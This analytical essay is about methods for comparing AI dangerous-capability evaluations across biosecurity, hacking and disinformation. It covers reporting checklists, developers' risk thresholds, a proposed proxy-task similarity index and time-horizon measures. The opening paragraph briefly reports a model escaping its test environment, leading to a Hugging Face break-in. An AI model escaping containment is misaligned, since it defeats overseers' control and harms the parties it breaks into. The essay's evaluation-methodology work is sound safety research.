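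A hacking version of STREAM would also need additions. One is a separate question about whether a model could have seen the answers in training, which the summary checklist lacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. But OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material before, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Hacking reports should also describe how testers stopped the model from leaving the test environment, given the escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

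Under one item, a report should say which results would show that a model has a dangerous capability and which would rule it out. This is likely to be harder to satisfy outside biology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* starts with chemical and biological risks partly because experts seem to agree more about the capability thresholds there than on many other topics. A team testing a model's hacking ability can be asked the same question but may have no agreed answer to give.

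Disinformation would need something closer to a new standard. STREAM's checklist is for benchmarks, which are sets of questions with scored answers. Persuasion experiments measure changes in belief, so whether the test used multiple choice or short answers is irrelevant. Readers need to know who took part, what the comparison group read and how long the effect lasted. STREAM's preliminary guidance on studies with human participants would probably be a better starting point.

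The standard also covers only the quality of the reporting, so a biology report and a hacking report could satisfy every item without their scores being comparable. A reader could still check whether both teams had tested the model with its safeguards switched off.

### From hacking techniques to influence techniques

ATT&CK is a catalogue of hacking techniques maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. It groups them by goal, such as getting into a network, staying there or stealing data, so analysts investigating different break-ins can describe them with the same labels. DISARM applies this idea to disinformation. It grew out of AMITT, a catalogue that security and misinformation researchers released in 2019.

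The layout carried over well. DISARM also sorts techniques under goals, and it has a companion list of countermeasures. But much of the content had to be new. An influence campaign has no real equivalent of moving from one computer to another inside a network. DISARM also needed entries for studying an audience, developing a narrative, building a false reputation and getting people to turn up at a protest, none of which a hacker needs to do. It has a stage for assessing whether the campaign worked, which can be harder to tell than whether a hacker's data arrived.

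DISARM keeps some of ATT&CK's terms but changes their meaning. "Persistence" in ATT&CK means keeping access to a machine after someone restarts it or changes the password. In DISARM it means keeping a campaign going, for example by continuing to amplify its message and concealing who runs it. Counts of persistence techniques in the two catalogues therefore measure different things. The number of techniques is a poor guide to danger in any case, since a campaign that uses many of them may reach nobody.

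A biological counterpart to ATT&CK would face a different obstacle, a shortage of examples. Zhang notes that ATT&CK and similar catalogues describe behaviour that investigators have already observed. Investigators see new examples of hacking every day but have seen very few of biological attacks.

### Common severity floors and separate thresholds

Many AI developers publish frameworks that list which capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. According to Zhang, nearly all of these frameworks set thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The treatment of persuasion is much less settled, and OpenAI has handled it in three different ways in three years.

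The trial version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, rated persuasion on the same scale as cybersecurity and weapons, from "low" to "critical". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion. Under this version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it judges the risk plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, without going through them one by one, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what the company would do instead, including restricting the use of its products in political campaigns and investigating influence operations.

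There is a reasonable case for this, because a test of how persuasive a model's text is can't show whether anyone will read it, so it may not track potential harm closely. But the criteria also favour sudden disasters over gradual harms such as a loss of trust in elections, which would be hard to count even if it did great damage. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected strongly to dropping persuasion. It also argued, mainly about AI autonomy, that a developer who defends only against attacks it can describe in detail is bound to fail.

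Legal requirements then brought manipulation back into consideration. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, names four risks that signatories have to assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet the requirements of the code and of a Californian law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers all four risks and sets out three tiers of capability for each except manipulation, which has none. It describes the company's approach to manipulation as exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

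Monitoring makes sense for a model that runs on OpenAI's own computers. It doesn't work for gpt-oss, which anyone can run privately, although social media platforms can still look for the resulting campaigns. Google DeepMind instead added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025.

| OpenAI document | Biological and chemical weapons | Cybersecurity | Disinformation |
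|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 trial version | Low to critical | Low to critical | Low to critical, under "persuasion" |
| 2025, "High" | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with 2021 tools | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | No threshold |
| 2025, "Critical" | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Develops attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No threshold |
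| 2026 governance document | Three tiers | Three tiers | A named risk with no tiers |

In both biology and hacking, a model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. But the definitions of these levels have little in common. The High threshold in biology specifies a novice and a baseline of 2021 tools, whereas the High threshold in hacking specifies a target but no attacker. The 2026 document names small organisations as the attacker in its middle hacking tier, while its middle biology tier still refers to novices. A model could therefore reach the same level in both domains without being shown to be equally dangerous in both.

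OpenAI does share its severity floor across domains, and this requires an exchange rate between deaths and money. The 2026 document covers harms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident, or $20 million per death. The 2025 floor is vaguer, at "thousands" of deaths or "hundreds of billions" of dollars. If those mean 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, the rate is $100 million per death, five times as high. OpenAI doesn't present either figure as the value of a life, but moving from one floor to the other changes how large a financial loss has to be, relative to a death toll, before it counts.

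The 2026 floor also applies to a "single incident". Americans lose billions to investment scams, but those losses come from many separate frauds, and each would have to reach $1 billion by itself to pass the floor on financial grounds. The rule suits the rare catastrophes of biosecurity better than the gradual harms of fraud and disinformation.

These documents may change again soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI was still using the 2025 definition of that threshold when it announced on 1 September that Astra had reached it.

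Other companies' frameworks offer few numbers that could transfer between domains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because the thresholds used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Most also scored close to zero on looking for risks outside the familiar categories, so a harm outside those categories may never be given a threshold.

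### What a common procedure can compare

Scoring a completed checklist measures how thorough the analysis was, not how dangerous the domain is. If each step that the 2023 analyses covered fully gets one point and each step they covered partly gets half a point, disinformation scores 3 out of 6, while biosecurity and cybersecurity score 1.5 each. Disinformation scores highest because its analyst was the most thorough. Even as a measure of thoroughness, the tie is misleading, because the biosecurity analysis identified the threat clearly but contained nothing useful about future defences, while the cybersecurity analysis was vague about the threat but did cover defences.

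Comparing the answers shows which evidence is missing in each domain, which helps anyone deciding what research to fund. It also shows when two assessments assumed different attackers, baselines or safeguards. Within one domain, assessors can also use a fixed procedure to rank models, as OpenAI did when it judged Astra more capable at hacking than its predecessor.

Asking the same six questions of every threat is not enough to rank dangers between domains. A government choosing between a stockpile of vaccines and better security for hospital computers can use the questions to find out what it doesn't know about each. To decide how to divide the money, it also needs estimates of how likely each harm is and how much damage it would do, in units it is willing to trade against each other.

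## An index of similarity between safe and dangerous tasks

None of these procedures includes a way to calculate how closely a safe task resembles the dangerous task it stands for. Vaccaro and colleagues sketch one in their appendix. They give each task 18 ratings, combine the ratings of the safe and dangerous tasks into a similarity score, and convert that score into a probability that the safe task is a valid substitute.

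They present the index as an example and say that experiments and domain experts would have to settle the features, the weights and other details, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished tool. But a universal index would need the same parts, and some of the example's flaws get worse when the index is applied to another domain.

### From ratings to a probability

The worked example comes from biosecurity. The proxy task is to design a protocol for making a harmless protein from mail-order materials. The target task is to write a plan for acquiring biological materials that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Vaccaro and colleagues give both tasks hypothetical ratings between 0 and 1:

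| Group | Ratings (proxy task, then target task) |
|---|---|
| Cognitive demands | Complexity 0.6, 0.7; expertise 0.7, 0.8; type of reasoning 0.8, 0.8; time horizon 0.4, 0.5 |
| Knowledge | Programming 0.2, 0.1; chemistry 0.8, 0.9; biology 0.7, 0.8; physics 0.3, 0.4; social engineering (tricking people) 0.2, 0.1; materials 0.3, 0.4 |
| Resources | Tools 0.5, 0.6; breadth of information 0.6, 0.7; coordination 0.3, 0.4; materials 0.4, 0.6 |
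| Risk | Detectability 0.9, 0.3; reversibility 0.8, 0.4; potential scale 0.2, 0.8; immediacy 0.3, 0.7 |

The tasks are nearly alike in the first three groups, where no rating differs by more than 0.2, and very different in the fourth.

Each feature also has a weight, which depends on the domain. Chemistry would presumably count for a lot in biosecurity and for nothing in disinformation. If *p* is the proxy's rating on a feature, *t* the target's rating, *w* the weight, and Σ means adding up over all 18 features, the similarity *S* is:

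S = Σ(w × p × t) ÷ [Σ(w × p) × Σ(w × t)]

The numerator is large when both tasks have high ratings on the same heavily weighted features. The denominator is meant to stop a task from looking similar to every other task just because all its ratings are high.

A logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, then turns similarity into a probability:

P(valid) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ × S))

A proxy task is "valid" if uplift on it and uplift on the target task correlate at 0.25 or higher. Vaccaro and colleagues report a similarity of 0.78 for the example. They assume β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59 for illustration, which gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid.

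The proposed validation protocol would replace these assumptions with data. Researchers would collect many pairs of proxy and target tasks, measure uplift on both tasks in each pair, and calculate each pair's similarity. They would then check whether uplift on the proxies correlates with uplift on the targets, and fit the curve to the pairs that passed and failed.

### Where the 0.78 comes from

The example refers to biosecurity weights "above", but the appendix doesn't list any. Anyone who wants to reproduce the 0.78 has to guess them.

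Equal weights that add up to 1 are a natural starting point. The products of the ratings add up to 5.42, the proxy's ratings to 9 and the target's to 10, so the similarity is (5.42 ÷ 18) ÷ (9 ÷ 18 × 10 ÷ 18), or 1.08. If every weight is 1 instead, the similarity is 5.42 ÷ (9 × 10), or 0.06, even though the tasks and the relative importance of the features are the same. The weights appear once on the top of the fraction and twice on the bottom, so multiplying them all by 18 divides the similarity by 18. An evaluator could therefore get 0.78 from any set of positive weights by scaling them, for example with equal weights of about 0.077.

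Requiring the weights to add up to 1 fixes the scaling, but the score still has no fixed maximum. With equal weights, the proxy scores 1.22 against itself, the target scores 1.18, and a task rated 1 on one feature and 0 on the rest would score 18. A chemistry exercise rated 1 for chemistry and 0 for everything else scores 1.62 against the acquisition plan (the target), more than the plan scores against itself.

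Vaccaro and colleagues probably had in mind a weighted version of cosine similarity, a standard measure that treats each list of ratings as an arrow and compares the arrows' directions. (The double bars in their denominator usually denote the length of an arrow, but in the printed formula they enclose a single number.) The weighted cosine is:

cosine = Σ(w × p × t) ÷ √[Σ(w × p²) × Σ(w × t²)]

Scaling the weights does not change the index, and a task compared with itself always scores 1. *The Task Space*, a related system for comparing tasks used in research on teams, lists cosine similarity as one of the standard options.

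With equal weights, the cosine for the example is 0.90. It rises to 0.99 without the four risk features and falls to 0.65 on those four alone. Weighting the risk features five times as heavily as the others gives 0.78, the published figure. Many other weightings would also give 0.78, so the match doesn't show which weights Vaccaro and colleagues used.

That weighting would also be hard to defend, because it gives 59% of the total weight to features on which a safe proxy is supposed to differ from its target. A difference in risk should count against a proxy only if it affects how much the AI helps. Detectability might affect this, because someone who has to avoid suspicion can't just order from the nearest supplier, and advice on getting around that may be the most useful thing a model provides. The potential scale of the harm is less likely to affect it, since a protocol is not necessarily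 harder to write when the product is deadlier.

### Unrelated tasks with high scores

Ordinary cosine similarity also has a flaw. When ratings can't be negative, even unrelated tasks look fairly similar, because no two arrows can point more than 90 degrees apart. If all 18 ratings for two tasks were random numbers between 0 and 1, the cosine would average about 0.75, only slightly below 0.78.

One fix is to subtract 0.5 from every rating before computing the cosine, so that low ratings become negative. The cosine between randomly rated tasks then averages about 0. For the biosecurity example, it falls from 0.90 to 0.41 overall and from 0.65 to −0.92 on the four risk features. The negative value describes the tasks better, because one task is rated high and the other low on each of those features.

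This repair creates a new problem when evaluators apply the index to disinformation. Two disinformation tasks would normally both be rated 0 for chemistry, biology, physics and both kinds of materials. After the subtraction, those five features count as strong agreement. Even if the other 13 ratings were random, the similarity would average more than 0.5 because neither task involves a laboratory. Evaluators could give those features no weight in disinformation, or subtract each feature's average rating in the domain instead of 0.5. Either way, they would need to calibrate the index separately for each domain.

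Cosine similarity also ignores the overall level of the ratings. If every rating of the target were halved to describe a much easier version, the similarity between the two versions would still be 1. This is a serious flaw in a tool for choosing proxies because, as with picoCTF, success on an easy version may not carry over to a hard one. Ordinary distance, which adds up the squared differences between the ratings, would show the gap. It would also show which features differ most between two tasks. In the biosecurity example, the risk features account for 87% of the squared distance.

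Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a later version could also compare written descriptions of the tasks. A language model would turn each description into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, and the evaluator would take the cosine between the two embeddings. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, warn that such results can be arbitrary and show that in some simple models the cosines aren't even unique, so the same data can support different similarities. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from training embeddings for one purpose and comparing them for another, and that it disappears if every embedding has a length of 1. Even a well-defined cosine would only compare the descriptions, and those of a safe task and a dangerous one can differ by a single word, as in "grow a harmless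 strain" and "grow a lethal strain".

### A curve that approves almost every proxy

The illustrative curve makes the choice of similarity measure look less important than it is. It gives a 68% chance that the proxy is valid even when the two tasks have nothing in common (a similarity of 0), and a 91% chance at a similarity of 1.

The table compares it with a steeper, invented curve that runs from 5% at no similarity to 95% at full similarity.

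| Calculation for the biosecurity example | Similarity | Illustrative curve | Steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed formula, weights adding up to 1 | 1.08 | 92% | 97% |
| Printed formula, every weight equal to 1 | 0.06 | 70% | 7% |
| Cosine, equal weights | 0.90 | 90% | 91% |
| Cosine, risk features alone | 0.65 | 86% | 71% |
| Cosine, risk features weighted five times as heavily | 0.78 | 88% | 84% |
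| Cosine after subtracting 0.5, equal weights | 0.41 | 80% | 37% |

The proxy comes out as probably valid under every formula on the illustrative curve, but on the steeper curve the result depends heavily on the formula. Data are needed to determine which curve is more accurate, and the answer may differ between domains. In cybersecurity, where the AI can do most of the work on a computer, a fairly similar proxy may be good enough. In biology, one overlooked laboratory step could make a similar-looking proxy worthless.

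### How good a valid proxy has to be

The paper sets two different standards for validity. Its main text requires an R² above 0.25, where R² is the share of the variation in one measurement that another accounts for. The appendix requires a correlation of at least 0.25, which is a lower standard because R² is the square of the correlation, so the minimum R² is only about 0.06.

Medical researchers who validate surrogate endpoints are much stricter. In *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials* (2013), Mauguen, Pignon and colleagues class an R² of 0.25 or less as "poor" and one above 0.9 as "excellent". In *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (2025), Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues report that Germany's institute for assessing treatments regards a correlation of at least 0.85 as high. One surrogate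 they describe easily passes, since across 66 trials a treatment's effect on the rate of kidney function decline accounted for 97% of the variation in its effect on outcomes such as kidney failure.

One way to compare these standards is by how often a proxy would correctly rank two AI models by their uplift on the dangerous task. The last column assumes that uplift follows a bell-shaped distribution on both tasks.

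| Standard | Correlation | R² | Chance of ranking two models correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum in the appendix | 0.25 | 0.06 | 58% |
| Minimum in the main text | 0.50 | 0.25 | 67% |
| "High" in German assessments | 0.85 | 0.72 | 82% |
| Decline in kidney function | 0.98 | 0.97 | 94% |

A proxy that barely meets the appendix's standard is of little use to a developer deciding which model needs stronger safeguards, because a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls the German cut-offs arbitrary, and a lower standard may be reasonable for a quick first check. But the standard should depend on the decision, and biosecurity may need a stricter one than fraud does.

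### Why one result per pair is not enough

The appendix refers to a single proxy-target pair reaching a correlation of 0.25, but one pair of results isn't enough to calculate a correlation. If a team measures an uplift of 2 on the proxy and 3 on the target, it has one point on a graph. The protocol avoids this problem by calculating one correlation across all the pairs. That would show whether proxies in general predict their targets, but not which ones do, and the curve requires a separate judgment about each pair.

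The obvious fix is to test every pair with several AI models, but very little public data of this kind exists. In the results that Vaccaro and colleagues list, only two of Anthropic's models have uplift ratios both for planning to acquire a biological weapon and for reconstructing a virus. Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 on planning and 1.82 on reconstruction, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.5 and 1.32. The correlation is exactly 1, but this is uninformative because a straight line passes through any two points.

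Testing more models only slowly reduces the risk of a correlation arising by luck. A proxy unrelated to its target would still reach a correlation of 0.25 about 42% of the time with three models, 24% with ten and 9% with thirty. A safer rule would require the lower end of the correlation's margin of error to exceed the minimum, not just the estimate.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest choosing the index's weights from data, by picking those that maximise the number of task pairs with a high enough correlation. But the weights don't affect how much an AI helped anyone, so the correlations stay the same and every set of weights gives the same count. Researchers could instead choose the weights whose similarity scores best predict which pairs have a high enough correlation.

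The index has 18 weights and two curve parameters to adjust, so it could easily fit the data well by accident. Mauguen and colleagues checked their own model by leaving out one cancer trial at a time, fitting the model to the others and using it to predict the missing trial's effect on survival. In all 17 trials that compared chemotherapy after surgery with no chemotherapy, the actual effect fell within the predicted range. Researchers could test the index similarly, leaving out one task pair at a time. To test whether it transfers, they would have to leave out a whole domain.

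### The dangerous task still has to be measured

The protocol requires researchers to measure uplift on the target task, which they usually can't do in biosecurity. This is less of an obstacle in the worked example, because the target is only a written plan, and developers have already asked volunteers to write such plans under controlled conditions. But a plan is a proxy for what an attacker would do. The index is therefore easiest to validate on targets that evaluators can test directly, which are also the targets for which they need it least.

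Researchers could fit the curve in cybersecurity, where they can sometimes run the real task with permission, and then use it in biosecurity. This would save much work, but it assumes that a given similarity implies the same validity in both domains, which researchers would have to prove to justify a universal index. A measure's validity can differ even between two kinds of cholesterol drug. According to Taylor and colleagues, LDL cholesterol predicts the effect of statins on cardiovascular deaths but appears to be less predictive for fibrates.

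A less ambitious approach is partial pooling, which estimates each group separately while pulling the estimates towards their common average. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* uses models of this general kind for surrogates whose predictive value varies between classes of treatment. A similar model could give each domain its own curve while using some information from the others, but it would need at least a few results from biosecurity to estimate how different that domain is.

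Harmless but demanding laboratory work could supply some of them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with either a language model or only the internet to help them. They attempted five tasks that together represent the steps of reverse genetics, a method for producing a virus from its genetic code. A researcher could treat those tasks as the target and check which written tests predict a model's uplift on them, though this wouldn't show whether the tests predict uplift on the most dangerous task.

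*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, makes two useful recommendations for such trials. Every participant should attempt every part of the procedure, because otherwise people who fail early provide no data on the later steps. Researchers should also measure physical results, such as how much light passes through a sample, instead of relying on an observer's note that someone obtained "a high yield".

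### Ratings with a fixed meaning

The index also depends on what its ratings mean. A high rating for chemistry knowledge is reasonably clear, but "type of reasoning" is a category, and a rating of 0.8 can't show which type a task involves. A biologist and a hacker who both give a task 0.8 for complexity may have very different tasks in mind. If so, a shared index would be combining numbers that aren't comparable, even before it weighted them.

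*The Task Space* handles this by asking raters simple questions. Most are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the task has an objectively correct solution. About 23 people rate each task, and the score is the average of their answers, so 0.8 on a yes-or-no question means that 80% said yes.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) also uses 18 scales, though different ones. They cover fields of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above, and every level has a written description and three example questions. When five people rated a sample of questions, their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The language model GPT-4o then rated more than 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. In a check, its ratings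 had an average correlation of 0.86 with those the five people had settled on together.

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 AI models would answer correctly. When they compared a question that a model got right with one that it got wrong, the predictions gave the first a higher chance of success about 81% of the time on tasks not used to fit them, and 75% of the time on entirely new benchmarks. This is encouraging for a shared rating system, because a level-3 reasoning demand is meant to be the same in a chemistry question as in a programming question. But the study tested AI models answering text questions by themselves. It didn't measure uplift in people, and the scales don't cover work done by hand.

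### Missing features

Manual skill is the most obvious gap in the index for biology. The "materials" feature in the resources group could record whether a task needs a sample or a chemical, but no feature records whether someone has to handle that material without contaminating it. *The Task Space*, by contrast, begins with two questions about physical effort.

The omission could matter a lot, because AI may help much more with some kinds of biological work than with others. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* found substantial uplift when novices worked on biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest ones. A laboratory task on the same subject could get nearly the same 18 ratings, and someone using the index would then conclude that the computer study predicts uplift in the laboratory.

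Disinformation needs more additions. Four of the six knowledge features concern natural science or materials, and none covers knowledge of a language, a culture or a political dispute. No feature covers whether the propagandist has an audience, whether that audience trusts the source, or how long a change of mind lasts. "Potential scale" is the closest to a measure of reach, but a false story could reach millions of people whether or not its author has any followers. A laboratory test in which paid participants read an article could therefore look very similar to a real campaign, even though the researchers supplied the readers.

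For cybersecurity, the index has a feature for programming but none for the target's defences. Breaking into an unmonitored test system may require the same programming knowledge as breaking into a bank whose security team is watching for intruders. The ratings for complexity or detectability might reflect the difference, but they would have to capture a lot that the programming feature misses.

Adding an important feature isn't enough if the formula averages it with all the others. If planning a biology experiment and carrying it out both get the proxy's ratings from the worked example on all 18 features, their cosine similarity is 1. Adding a nineteenth feature for manual skill, rated 0.1 for planning and 0.9 for carrying out, lowers the similarity only to 0.95. Yet a novice who can't do the manual work will fail, however good the plan is.

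Zhou and colleagues illustrate a stricter approach with a system whose abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2. It will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability falls short and its strength elsewhere doesn't make up for that. A similarity index could likewise reject any proxy task that leaves out a skill essential to the dangerous task. Experts in each domain would have to identify those skills.

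Many dangerous projects also consist of several tasks. A public review of the preprint on PREreview objected that the paper treats tasks as fairly separate units. An attacker could break a harmful project into harmless-looking steps and get help with each over days or weeks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest extending the index to sets of tasks by averaging the similarity between every proxy and every target, but this average can favour the wrong tests. If three proxies each match one of three steps perfectly and have a similarity of 0.4 with the other two, the average is 0.6. Three vague proxies with a similarity of 0.7 to every step would score higher. It would be better to find the closest proxy for each step and report the lowest of those similarities. The well-matched set would then score 1 and the vague one 0.7, and a set with no close proxy for one step would score low however well it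 covered the rest.

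## Predicting results on untested tasks

Using a similarity index assumes that a task's features help predict what will happen when people attempt it. Otherwise, two tasks could have identical ratings and opposite results. The most direct test comes from research on teamwork. Vaccaro and colleagues borrowed their approach partly from *The Task Space*, a study led by Xinlan Emily Hu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Abdullah Almaatouq worked on both papers.

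### Groups against individuals

Hu's team studied when groups do better than people working alone. Online workers rated 102 tasks, taken from published experiments, on most of 24 features, such as whether people can usefully divide the task into parts. The researchers then built 20 of the tasks at three levels of difficulty and had 1,231 people work on them alone, in threes or in sixes. They compared each group with the same number of people who had worked separately. Strong group advantage is the group's score divided by the best score among those people, and weak group advantage is the group's score divided by the score of one of them picked at random.

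Across the 20 tasks, groups did anywhere from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual, and they had a strong advantage on only 5. A well-known 1984 typology puts writing advertisements and constructing words in the same category because both involve generating ideas, but of the two, groups had a strong advantage only at constructing words.

The researchers fitted a statistical model based on the features to 15 of the tasks, then used it to predict results on the other five. The typical error for strong group advantage was 0.28, compared with 0.37 for a model based on the typology's categories. The categories did no better than simply predicting the average of the earlier tasks. For weak group advantage, the errors were 0.58 and 0.77. Since R² compares squared errors, these figures imply an R² of about 1 − (0.28 ÷ 0.37)², or 0.43, on the five held-out tasks. MIT Sloan's press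 release about the study, *How can managers best design teams and tasks?* (2026), gives a range of 40% to 43%.

That passes the minimum R² of 0.25 in Vaccaro and colleagues' main text, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for proxy tasks, a manager comparing two untested tasks could correctly pick the one that favours groups more in about 73% of cases. If the model predicts a ratio of 1.1, an error of typical size would put the true ratio at 0.82 or 1.38, so the group could be clearly worse than its best member or much better. The test also covered only five tasks, and the researchers calculated their margins of error by resampling results from those five, so the margins don't measure how well the model would predict results on other tasks.

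Whether a task has a demonstrably correct answer was the most useful feature for predicting both strong and weak group advantage. Other features mattered for only one. For example, whether a task has several possible outcomes ranked fifth for strong advantage and second to last for weak. The typology's own features, rated on a continuous scale, predicted strong advantage nearly as well as the full set (an error of 0.31) but were almost useless for weak advantage (0.76). The tasks and groups were the same, but strong advantage compares the group with the best individual and weak advantage compares it with a random one. An evaluator worried about the most capable plotter may therefore need different features from one worried about the average fraudster, even if they use the same tasks.

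The same feature can also have opposite effects on different tasks. When the researchers made a room-assignment puzzle harder, groups did better relative to the average individual, but when they made a game of Whac-a-Mole harder, groups did worse. A single weight for difficulty would have the wrong sign for one of the two tasks.

The study's conditions were very different from those of AI misuse. Participants worked with other people rather than an AI model, on harmless tasks that most people could do in a short session with little training. *The Task Space* warns that extending the method to real organisations won't be trivial, because work there requires specialised skills and conditions keep changing. Growing a virus or running a months-long influence campaign is more like that work than like the tasks in the study.

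### Demand scales on unfamiliar tests

The demand scales of Zhou and colleagues are the closest equivalent for AI models. On the accuracy measure used in the section on the index, predictions based on the scales scored 84% on familiar kinds of task, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entirely new benchmarks.

The researchers compared the scales with two methods that predict results from a question's wording. The first converted the words into standard lists of numbers and scored 74% on new tasks. The second, a fine-tuned language model, matched the demand scales on familiar tasks but fell to 79% on new ones. It also needed 300 hours on a specialised chip for each AI model whose results it predicted, while the scales needed four seconds on an ordinary processor. General descriptions of what a question demands seem to carry over to new tasks better than patterns in its wording, which is encouraging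 for a shared metric.

Predictions lost accuracy on new benchmarks mostly for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Accuracy fell by 5 to 11 percentage points for these models, compared with 1 to 6 for others. This is a problem for safety testing because evaluators usually worry about the most capable models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions. The best models succeeded fairly often even at the top level of their scales. The strongest model they tested, OpenAI's o1, dates from 2024, so the shortage would be worse today.

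They also point out that many of their benchmarks made quite different combinations of demands, so the training data left large gaps. An evaluator who fitted a formula to hacking tasks and applied it to biology would have the same problem. Both kinds of task might be rated on the same scale for logical reasoning, but if no hacking task combines moderate reasoning with advanced knowledge of natural science, the formula would be fitted without any data on that combination. The gap is already visible for disinformation, because only about 300 of the 16,108 questions tested the understanding of other people's minds to any useful extent.

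### A single general ability

Task features would matter less if one general ability explained how well a model does on every task. Statisticians look for such an ability by giving each model a single number and checking how much of a table of scores those numbers can reproduce.

Predicting results on untested tasks can work well within one domain. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) gave each of 26 AI models a single ability score and each of 228 software tasks a single difficulty score. Their approach predicted success on unfamiliar families of tasks better than the existing method. They also describe the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score in a similar way. Vaccaro and colleagues cite research showing that safety benchmark scores often rose with general capability.

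Some of this agreement may exist only because scores rise over time. Suppose four successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a biology test and 10, 20, 50 and 80 on a hacking test. The correlation is 0.98, but it would be the same if the developer had improved the two skills by separate methods. If the developer then trained a model only for hacking, its biology score would no longer predict its hacking score.

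In the ability profiles that Zhou and colleagues drew up, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while logical and quantitative reasoning improved in models trained to reason step by step. A large, older model might know more virology than a small reasoning model but be worse at planning an attack. Zhou and colleagues also object that factors extracted from scores depend heavily on which models and tests the researchers included. The *ADELE technical blog*, from the same team, proposes defining a moderate number of abilities in advance instead.

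None of these analyses fits a single factor to benchmarks for dangerous biology and hacking together. Even if biology scores and hacking scores each had a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would be only 0.81. Someone who used biology scores to decide which of two models was better at hacking would be wrong about one time in five. That accuracy is good enough for choosing which model to test first, but not for skipping the hacking test.

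There is less reason to expect persuasion to follow the same factor. Reasoning models did better on the questions about other people's minds, but those questions have correct answers, such as where someone will look for a marble that was moved while she was away. A propagandist's success depends on the audience, the message and the propagandist's ability, and nobody can mark a slogan right or wrong in advance. Groups in *The Task Space* found advertisement writing hard for much the same reason, as they got caught up in discussing whether an advertisement was appealing.

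### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI models in a unit that looks as if it should work anywhere. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. If *t* is that time in minutes, the usual formula is:

log(odds of success) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how much harder a task gets each time its length doubles. On METR's software tasks, β averages roughly 0.6. At that value, a model with an α of 3 would succeed on half of 32-minute tasks, 65% of 16-minute tasks and 35% of 64-minute tasks.

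The best models' horizon on software tasks doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's figure of 131 days for the period since 2023. Estimates for individual models are much less certain. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20.

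METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon measure to other kinds of task. Science questions, mathematics contests and programming had broadly similar horizons. When models had to operate a computer through its visual interface, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly. The measure did not work for questions about videos, because a video's length was a poor guide to its difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos of under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Even within software, a plausible unit can fail, as when the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

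Researchers have also applied the measure to hacking. Peters (2025) used five hacking benchmarks and gave the models one attempt at each task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the firm Lyptus Research, which recruited ten security professionals. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, rather than 50%.

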